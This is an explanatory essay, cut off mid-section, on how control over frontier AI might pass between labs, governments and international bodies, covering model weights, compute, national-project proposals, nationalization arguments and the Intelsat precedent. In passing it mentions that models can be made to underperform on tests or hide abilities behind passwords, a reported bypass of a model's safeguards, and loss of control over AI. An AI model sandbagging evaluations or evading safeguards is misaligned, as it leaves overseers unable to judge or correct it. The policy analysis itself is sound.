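# Handoffs of control over frontier AI between labs, states and international bodies

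## What control over frontier AI consists of and how it can change hands

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the means of building them. Private companies, known in the field as labs, build most of these systems today. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many plans for advanced AI assume that the labs will not stay in charge. In some, a government takes over the work; in others, a group of states shares it; and in a few, rival states join later. Such a change is called a handoff, which means that a different actor gains effective control over frontier AI, whether or not legal ownership changes.

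Control over frontier AI has at least seven parts: model weights, compute, training code and data, the people who know how to use them, the authority to release a model, legal title, and the claim on profits. Different actors can hold different parts at the same time.

### The parts of the bundle

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, calls them the "numerical parameters often described as the model's brains". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips with no further help from the company that trained it. Goldman was reporting on OpenAI's decision to publish one model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property private, so the public gained one component of control, for one model.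 *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that weights can be distributed worldwide in hours, unlike nuclear capability.

Compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) is heavy, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Very few firms make those chips, and Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Labs also tend to get their compute through partnerships with large technology companies, so a third party may already own the chips before any government gets involved.

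Whoever holds a model's weights still needs the training code, the data and unpublished methods to build the next model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists protecting "algorithmic secrets" as a separate problem from protecting weights. The holder also needs researchers who can make the methods work, and those researchers can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

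Owners of know-how can also share it without gaining any say in how it is used. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and some scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The United States shut both countries out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. It covers use inside the organisation that built the model, because a lab can set a new model to work on its successor before any customer sees it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for American legislation that cover this internal use. According to InfoCom's summary, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asks for risk assessments of internal training and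 use, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. He would also allow the training or deployment of a model to be blocked if its capabilities outpace its safeguards. Such a law would take much of the release authority away from labs without moving the weights.

Some of that authority had already moved without a law. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both labs remained private companies. The power to decide who gets access also matters abroad, since many countries have no frontier lab. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines how willing states are to stop their companies from supplying models to such countries.

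Legal title to a lab matters, but whoever holds it doesn't necessarily receive the profits or oversee the lab. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, with the aim of sending every American an annual payment. Wu asks which forms of public ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. A form of ownership may do one without the other. For example, a treasury could collect half of a lab's dividends and have no vote on what the lab releases.

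At the other extreme, a thief can have possession with no title at all. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American labs, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He does not document this suspicion.

In one well-documented case, one part of control moved by agreement at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons research site. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). An OpenAI representative later arrived with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases that held the weights, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* (Keating, *What happened when they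 installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, 2026). By August 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The government got a working copy on its own chips, while OpenAI kept the original, its staff and its say over everyone else's access.

### Formal and effective control

When different parties hold different parts of control, the one with the legal right to decide may not be the one who actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how the two separate.

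A superior has the formal right to choose among several projects. A subordinate proposes one. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth, and the superior succeeds with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. An informed superior picks her own favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. An uninformed superior is afraid of picking something terrible, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. On average his favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

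$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp: she has the authority on paper and he has it in fact.

A example with invented numbers shows how large that term can get. Suppose a ministry has full legal power over a lab but understands only one release decision in five ($E = 0.2$), while the lab's staff understand nine in ten ($e = 0.9$). The ministry then makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves the lab's choice in 72%. In the other 8%, neither the ministry nor the lab understands enough to decide, so nothing goes ahead.

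The ministry could remedy this by hiring experts to raise $E$, but it would have to pay their salaries, and Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. They also find that real authority shifts to subordinates when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when there are several superiors, especially if they must agree unanimously before they intervene. Urgent decisions and multiple superiors both seem likely in frontier AI. If the model carries over, a council of ten governments that needs unanimity to overrule its engineers would have less effective control than a single ministry with the same formal powers.

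The rubber-stamp argument may not carry over cleanly to frontier AI. Rubber-stamping a subordinate's favourite project makes sense only if that project is, on average, good for the superior. If a lab's preferred release might do catastrophic harm, an uninformed government could do better by refusing every release.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard for control: identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still makes a difference, and they must answer for it if they fail to act. They distinguish institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to order a stop, from technical control, which requires that someone can actually monitor or stop the AI system. Aghion and Tirole did not need this distinction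 because, in their model, a chosen project goes ahead as chosen. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a power to stop is only a claim if nobody has used or tested it. By this standard, a government that owns a lab but cannot interpret its safety tests has very little control.

### The three transfers

A transfer of control from a lab to a state produces a national project, which is frontier AI development directed by one government, whoever formally owns the assets. Barnett and Scher name three ways this could happen: the government nationalizes existing labs, starts its own project, or partners with companies. They also note that taking over one lab is probably not enough, because a successful project would have to absorb or block the others. A government can also gain control gradually, without a formal takeover, as Washington was doing in 2026.

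Internationalization is the transfer of control from a state to a joint international body. How much control moves depends on whether the partners govern or only contribute. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies pool money, chips and talent. He expects Washington to notify and consult the others but make the final decisions itself. Formal control would then hardly move. The allies would gain some effective control, because they could leave with their resources, and Belfield thinks the project would have to act in ways that most of them accept.

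In the remaining transfer, a coalition of allies expands to include rivals. Belfield's plan puts this step last, through agreements with adversaries, after a pilot project, a gradual increase in investment and the absorption of other projects. Unlike in ordinary enlargement, the new member may be the state that the coalition was trying to outpace.

### Why anyone would plan for this

No actor has everything needed to control frontier AI, so the risks of transferring control can't be avoided simply by starting with the right holder. Labs have the skill, while states have the force and legal authority to compel a company, punish a thief and call on intelligence services to protect a data centre. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no lab's security would reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee, let alone a capable state.

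When one state alone holds frontier AI, the problem is different, because other states have to wonder how it will use the technology. Belfield expects them to respond by racing or by threatening conflict. The Cairo Review describes a milder form of this suspicion that already exists. Chinese analysts take the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, as proof that Washington will override private safety commitments, and American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. One government's promise of restraint does little to ease such suspicions, since outsiders cannot see whether it keeps the promise. Governments that share a project can watch each other and object, which gives states outside it somewhat better grounds for trust.

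Belfield ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them (legitimacy, safety, low rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse) and the national project comes first on security. The private project comes first only on feasibility, where the allied one comes last. On his ranking, the existing private arrangement is therefore the most feasible but among the least desirable to keep, which is roughly why people think in terms of a sequence of arrangements. These are one scholar's judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and a lasting authoritarian outcome. They would rather have states build the means to halt frontier development altogether.

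### Four tests of a successful handoff

A handoff should be authorised, meaning that both the party giving up control and the party receiving it have the right to do so. This can be hard to establish. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had raised the alarm, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision between them, and that nobody could say clearly who had the authority to make it.

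A handoff should also be complete, meaning that everything the parties agreed to move has moved and the old holder has kept back nothing relevant. This is difficult with model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Someone should be responsible for the model at every point in a handoff. If a lab stands down its monitoring team on Friday and the ministry's team starts on Monday, the model runs all weekend with nobody answerable for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on, so outsiders may not notice the gap.

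Finally, to keep the system safe through the handoff, the new holder must guard the model and understand its faults at least as well as the old one did. Barnett and Scher ask which of the labs' institutions a national project should carry over, and suggest safety teams, independent attempts to break the lab's safety methods, and commitments to take specific precautions once a model reaches a set level of capability.

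A handoff can pass some of these tests and fail others. If an armed group seized a lab and everything in it, but kept all the monitoring staff at work and all the safeguards running, the transfer would still be unauthorised.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab called Corvus agrees to move the weights of its best model to a guarded government facility and deletes its own copies. Corvus keeps its staff and its chips, which stay in its data centres. The facility sends the weights there in encrypted form whenever the model has to run. The Corvus board still decides who may use the model. It is unclear whether Corvus or the government controls the model under this arrangement.

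Corvus still controls the model for most purposes. The government has gained a veto, because it can refuse to send Corvus the weights, but it has no chips to run the model on, no staff to improve it and no right to offer it to anyone. The veto also loses value with time, since Corvus can train a better model next year and keep those weights itself. If somebody at Corvus kept a copy of the old weights, the government has no veto.

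## The case for a national project first, shared internationally later

In the Corvus example, neither the lab nor the government fully controlled the model. One way to resolve this is for a single government to take charge of frontier AI, guard it through the most dangerous years, and bring other countries in once it has a secure lead. Supporters argue that the order matters because companies can't protect the technology from foreign intelligence services, and rival governments won't honor a deal while the race is close.

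### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known statement of the view is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him that spring (Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

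*IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. It expects Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI helps a novice make a bioweapon or someone discovers Chinese spies in the leading labs. Officials would respond late and clumsily, then move very fast. The essay compares this with March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP just weeks after most people had shrugged off Covid. The atomic bomb project took longer to get going. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

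Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, or a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the state. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach reads this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That seems fair about the scale, but Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, and he didn't think the government would have to own the labs.

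### Security and the chain of command

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone would justify a government project. In the *Situational Awareness* essay on lab security, he distinguishes the theft of model weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets, which he thinks could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He thinks labs could resist ordinary industrial espionage if they tried, because trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a lab that slows down by 10 percent to improve security falls behind its competitors, so each lab has a reason not to do it.

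A major state that made stealing the weights its top priority would be much harder to stop. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably get them even after a private crash programme to improve security. The expert estimated that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%. The government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and put guards around data centres, and it has agencies with long experience of state-backed attacks.

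Other evidence supports part of this argument. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes severe weaknesses in the labs and their supply chains. According to War on the Rocks, these include exposure to attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

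Government assistance is much less than a takeover, though. The Gladstone report treats these weaknesses as problems to solve whether or not the United States launches a national project, and a government takeover would not immediately end one of them, the reliance on Chinese-made components. This evidence makes a good case for heavy government involvement in security but a weaker one for merging the labs.

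The argument about command would apply even if every lab were secure. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first. He thinks a chief executive who commanded it could plausibly overthrow the US government without his staff's cooperation, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, and he sees no reason to make an exception for AI.

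Aschenbrenner also thinks events will move too fast for ordinary regulation. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. Someone might then have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months for safety while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government would handle this competently, but he thinks a startup under commercial pressure would do worse.

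### Allies first, adversaries after the race

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, also from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope of beginning with a treaty "fanciful". A government that believed AI was powerful enough to fear would also believe that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world. A state that cheated on an AI treaty might gain that dominance, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons and would have gained little by cheating to build some more.

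So he puts the agreement with adversaries after the race. For allies, he suggests a different arrangement that might resemble the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without mutual consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries would bring a broader industrial base. The project needs these things, so the allies would presumably join early.

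For everyone else, including countries that aren't democracies, he proposes a deal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and on the inspections and non-proliferation treaty that followed. They would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and the United States would promise not to use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win" and Beijing had no better option. The offer might also head off a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the project.

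These offers transfer very different amounts of control, and only the arrangement with allies would count as internationalization. Under the Quebec model, a British prime minister could veto some uses of the technology. China would get benefits and a promise but no say in how the project is run, and American military power would ultimately enforce the rules.

### The forecast in late 2026

The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't ended, so the forecast can't have failed yet. The idea of a national project reached official Washington quickly. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. By early November 2026, however, the labs had not merged, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies.

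The government's actions so far have been closer to pressure than to a national project. On 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the government compel the company to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models. The February dispute was about who sets the limits on military use, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about command, but it had little to do with theft and did not involve a joint effort.

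OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during the dispute that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Leicht expects the state to go further. In *Locked Down*, he argues that officials will drop their attachment to liberty and the free spread of technology once the danger is visible enough, and that modern states have far more power to lock a technology down than the rulers who faced the printing press. Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on the same mechanism.

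### How a national project might be assembled

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, oppose a US national project but describe how one might come about. Drawing on Aschenbrenner and on Amodei's earlier writing, they expect the government to begin modestly, by helping labs with security, funding data centres and controlling chip exports. Some of this was already happening in May 2025. The government might then form a public-private partnership to keep the American lead. That partnership could become a full national project if the government began to want a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a military lead large enough to dominate every other country.

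The project would then have to bring in the other developers. Barnett and Scher suggest offering companies inducements such as money, compute, good data and help with security, backed by legal compulsion. Foreign partners might join for access to resources and AI capabilities, or because of threatened sanctions. Barnett and Scher think this centralization could speed up the project and extend its lead, which might leave more time for safety. It would also make a later halt easier to arrange, because fewer developers would have to agree to stop.

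They leave most of the important steps unresolved. They don't know how the project would absorb other developers, and they want someone to work this out in advance because the process could be rushed and chaotic. They also leave open whether the project should be purely American, which countries might take part, how nations could slow their race, and what a decisive strategic advantage would consist of. In their scenario, Washington never hands control to a joint body, and it shares benefits to placate other nations. They favour a global halt instead, in which they think countries would take part on more equal terms.

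### Public ownership

Several prominent calls for nationalization in 2026 came from people with quite different aims. In August, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research and product development would go to public bodies modelled on the national laboratories and overseen by Congress. The data centres would run like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payout, and salaries would match those in the civil service.

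Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks superintelligence is close. Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the pursuit of AGI is fanciful and want public ownership partly to end it. The agencies they propose would concentrate on useful products and train fewer competing models. Someone who accepted their argument would have little reason to confine researchers to high-security sites.

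Senator Bernie Sanders is mainly concerned with who gets the money. The 50 percent stake in his bill would come from a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier and Nathan Sanders are wary of the plan in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026). They suggest that companies would give up stock expecting a government with money at stake to reward them with friendlier policies, and they prefer energy taxes and publicly run AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI through its collective work and should own it, and that any bailout should mean nationalization.

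The journalist Spencer Ackerman comes closest to Aschenbrenner's argument about command. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he clarified that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. But he also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, which is roughly where Aschenbrenner wants it.

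These arguments barely cover a later international step and don't depend on one. Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as proof that governments can run such labs, but don't suggest combining them. The senator's fund would give Americans a financial stake in American companies, and they might lose money if the US government shared control with other countries. Ackerman calls the matter a "sovereignty question", meaning the public's sovereignty over the owners. A government that took over a lab for any of these reasons could still share it with other countries later, but it would have promised its voters something other than international control.

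### What the sequence depends on

For the national project to result in international sharing, the United States must first gain a lasting lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would be healthy and a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He also says the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. That pause would reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

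Even Aschenbrenner doesn't think the lead is safe, because China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal the methods it lacks. The size of a lead is also hard to measure. Barnett and Scher point out that developers can make their models underperform on tests or lock abilities behind a password, and that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. This is a problem for a plan that offers China a deal when the race is clearly won, since both governments have to recognise that moment. Barnett and Scher also warn that announcing a national project could push China to race harder or threaten sabotage.

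The government must also be willing to share when it no longer has to. Aschenbrenner expects this because a generous offer would reduce the incentive for others to race or attack. That reason is strongest while rivals are still dangerous, but he wants to make the offer when they are close to beaten. Barnett and Scher think that binding commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible, which would leave only promises that a later president could drop. The Quebec Agreement did not stop the United States from shutting Britain out after the war.

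Finally, the project needs enough time before the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner would like the government to start a couple of years ahead, because it needs that long to secure the labs, merge them and prepare its officials. If it starts late, the weights may already have been stolen. Slower AI development would give the project more time but weaken the case for it, because Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate in that case. Kannegieter doubts the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's expectation of AGI by 2027.

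### The charge of concentrated power

Some critics worry that a national project would give one government too much power, and would rather keep several labs private. Aschenbrenner replies that power will be concentrated anyway, because training will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only two or three developers will be able to afford it. He therefore sees the choice as one between a government and a few executives. He calls his preference for the government "Burkean", after the conservative philosopher Edmund Burke, because it relies on long-standing institutions. He argues that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the US military could already seize power, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving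 private companies nuclear weapons.

He would add some safeguards. Congress, which knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, would be involved in this one, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Allies would provide a further check. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

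But some of the old checks depend on people refusing to obey. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator's robotic soldiers and police would never refuse, and an American president would have access to the same machines. A constitution may have less force when the government no longer needs its officers' cooperation. His reply is therefore more convincing for a government that still relies on human staff than for one that has had superintelligence for a few years. He concedes part of this, writing that the project is inevitable but not certain to be good, and that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate.

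## The case for a multinational project from the start

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government choosing to share frontier AI when it least needs partners. Others would agree the terms of sharing earlier, while the leading state still depends on other countries for chips, money and researchers. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill suggest Intelsat as a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). The United States used the organisation to share control of satellite communications with its allies in the 1960s, although it could have built the system alone.

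### How Washington came to share its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite a year later and kept a long lead in that field. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Lyndon Johnson's answer included a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May.

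AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone network, already had plans for its own satellite system. According to Forethought, officials disliked this mainly because of the Cold War. Most calls went between the United States and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve the poorer countries that Washington hoped to win over. AT&T was also working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. The military wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they could work with simple and perhaps portable stations.

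The State and Justice Departments wanted the satellite system to be publicly owned, while the Pentagon preferred private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long. Congress chose a middle course in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which made it national policy to build the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". The Act also authorized a new for-profit company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which "will not be an agency" of the government (section 301, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*). Existing telephone carriers and the general public each got half the shares and six of the fifteen board seats, and the president appointed the other three directors. The government therefore took charge of the technology's direction without nationalizing AT&T.

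The US government made this commitment before consulting any other country, and with little idea of how a partnership would work. Britain and Canada asked for talks in September 1962. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised their technology was too far behind, and decided to bargain as a bloc. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations because they feared Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country.

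On 20 August 1964, governments concluded the interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT became both the American member and the system's manager. It had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the agreements existed, and launched it in April 1965. So Intelsat's partners joined very early, but not quite at the start.

### The votes

Each member's quota determined its share of costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted American domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the US share.

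Forethought puts the US share at 60.1%. The annex to the treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists it as 61.0%, and the nineteen quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. Of the estimated $200 million cost, the United States would pay $122 million and Britain, with 8.4%, $16.8 million.

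The governing committee had to aim for unanimity and usually achieved it. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, and the United States had that majority by itself. Fourteen matters had a stricter rule. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay as manager. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The total needed was therefore

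$$61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5$$

and opponents could block a decision if they held more than 26.5. For some decisions about the first global system, the margin dropped to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement.

| Decision | Votes needed | Votes needed to block | Could Europe (30.5) block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Majority of votes cast | Half | No |
| Fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | More than 26.5 | Yes |
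| Some of these after sixty days | 69.5 | More than 30.5 | No |

The European quotas added up to exactly 30.5, and those of Canada, Australia and Japan to exactly 8.5. If the European members voted together, they could delay the choice of satellite for two months. After that, the United States could override them only if Canada, Australia and Japan all voted with it.

Using a US share of 60.1% instead of 61.0% barely changes the first blocking figure, which would be 27.4 instead of 26.5, but the difference becomes important when new members join. The agreement capped newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion. A US share of 61.0% could therefore fall to $61.0 \times 0.83 = 50.6$%, while a share of 60.1% could fall to 49.9%, and the United States would lose its majority. Forethought gives the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, which fits the treaty's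 61.0% and not Forethought's own 60.1%. The 60.1% may be a slightly later share, since 61.0% falls to about that level once newcomers hold 1.5% of the votes.

Enlargement also weakened the Europeans' veto. The United States always needed 12.5 votes beyond its own, but as membership grew, more members could supply them. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, Europe could no longer block any of the fourteen matters on its own. If newcomers had reached their 17% cap, Europe would have had 25.3 votes and needed more than 36.9 to block a decision.

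The partners also had less control than their votes implied, because COMSAT ran the system from day to day. It drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose most contractors and could place contracts of up to $500,000 without the committee's approval. Technicians from other member countries could help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve each technician. This put the committee in much the same position as the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

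### Quick terms and a date for renegotiation

Europe accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. The Americans were willing to give up influence in later years in exchange for control over the early decisions, above all the type of satellite, and they got the geostationary system they wanted.

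The agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Members would try to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. Whatever form these took, they had to protect members' investments, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give everyone who joined a chance to contribute to general policy.

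The conference opened on time, in February 1969. Leonard Marks, who led the American delegation, thought one meeting might be enough. Abbott Washburn, who attended for the White House, told the COMSAT History Project that it took 27 months to reach agreement. He said the central issue was whether and how to internationalize an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia, which the Americans had brought in to balance Europe, put together the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970.

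The definitive agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT gave up management after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the United States had wanted to prohibit.

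Any copy of this timetable would need to fix one weakness. Under Article XV of the 1964 agreement, the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The United States had to attend a conference by a certain date, but it lost nothing if the conference dragged on, and Forethought notes that the United States had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Terms meant to last a little over five years lasted eight and a half. Still, the United States did give up its majority under a promise it had made when it was much stronger than its partners. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to stage a transfer of control, though it is a single case.

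### An Intelsat for AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat is a useful model for an AGI project, alongside the usual examples of the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because they expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology. They argue that if there is going to be a multinational AGI project, it could start quickly by following Intelsat's method, which was to begin with a few allies, use weighted votes with supermajorities for important decisions, and agree on interim terms that left the hardest disputes for later. Intelsat took only two years from the American law to the signing of the agreement. They don't argue that a multinational project would be better than none.

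They also think that America's allies have more to bargain with than Europe did in 1964. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC play roles in the chip industry that no other company can currently fill. But this leverage would shrink if the United States built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. This is probably the best reason for negotiating early, since an ally that waits until the American lead is secure may have nothing left to bargain with.

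*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, January 2026) sets out a detailed design, which MacAskill calls work in progress and expects to be wrong in many of its specifics. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan matters more to that supply chain than most of these countries, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to improve the chance that China will join later. He would like the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did in 1963.

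The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. Anyone who wanted to use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in a training run would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill wants this monopoly, at least for a while, so that the project can slow down or pause for a few months at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this might bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

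Countries outside the project that refrained from frontier training and from attacks on members would receive cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, promises to respect their sovereignty and a share of the equity. The project would reserve 10% of its equity for these countries, dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the project's equity from the equal half. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

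A project that is multinational from the start can work only if every member government is able to stop its own companies from training frontier models. The US government would therefore need considerable power over American labs as soon as it joined, even if it never ran a national project.

### Would the partners have a real say?

In MacAskill's design, the United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Buyers can acquire another 23% in stages, but companies and individuals who do so get no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone, as it did in Intelsat.

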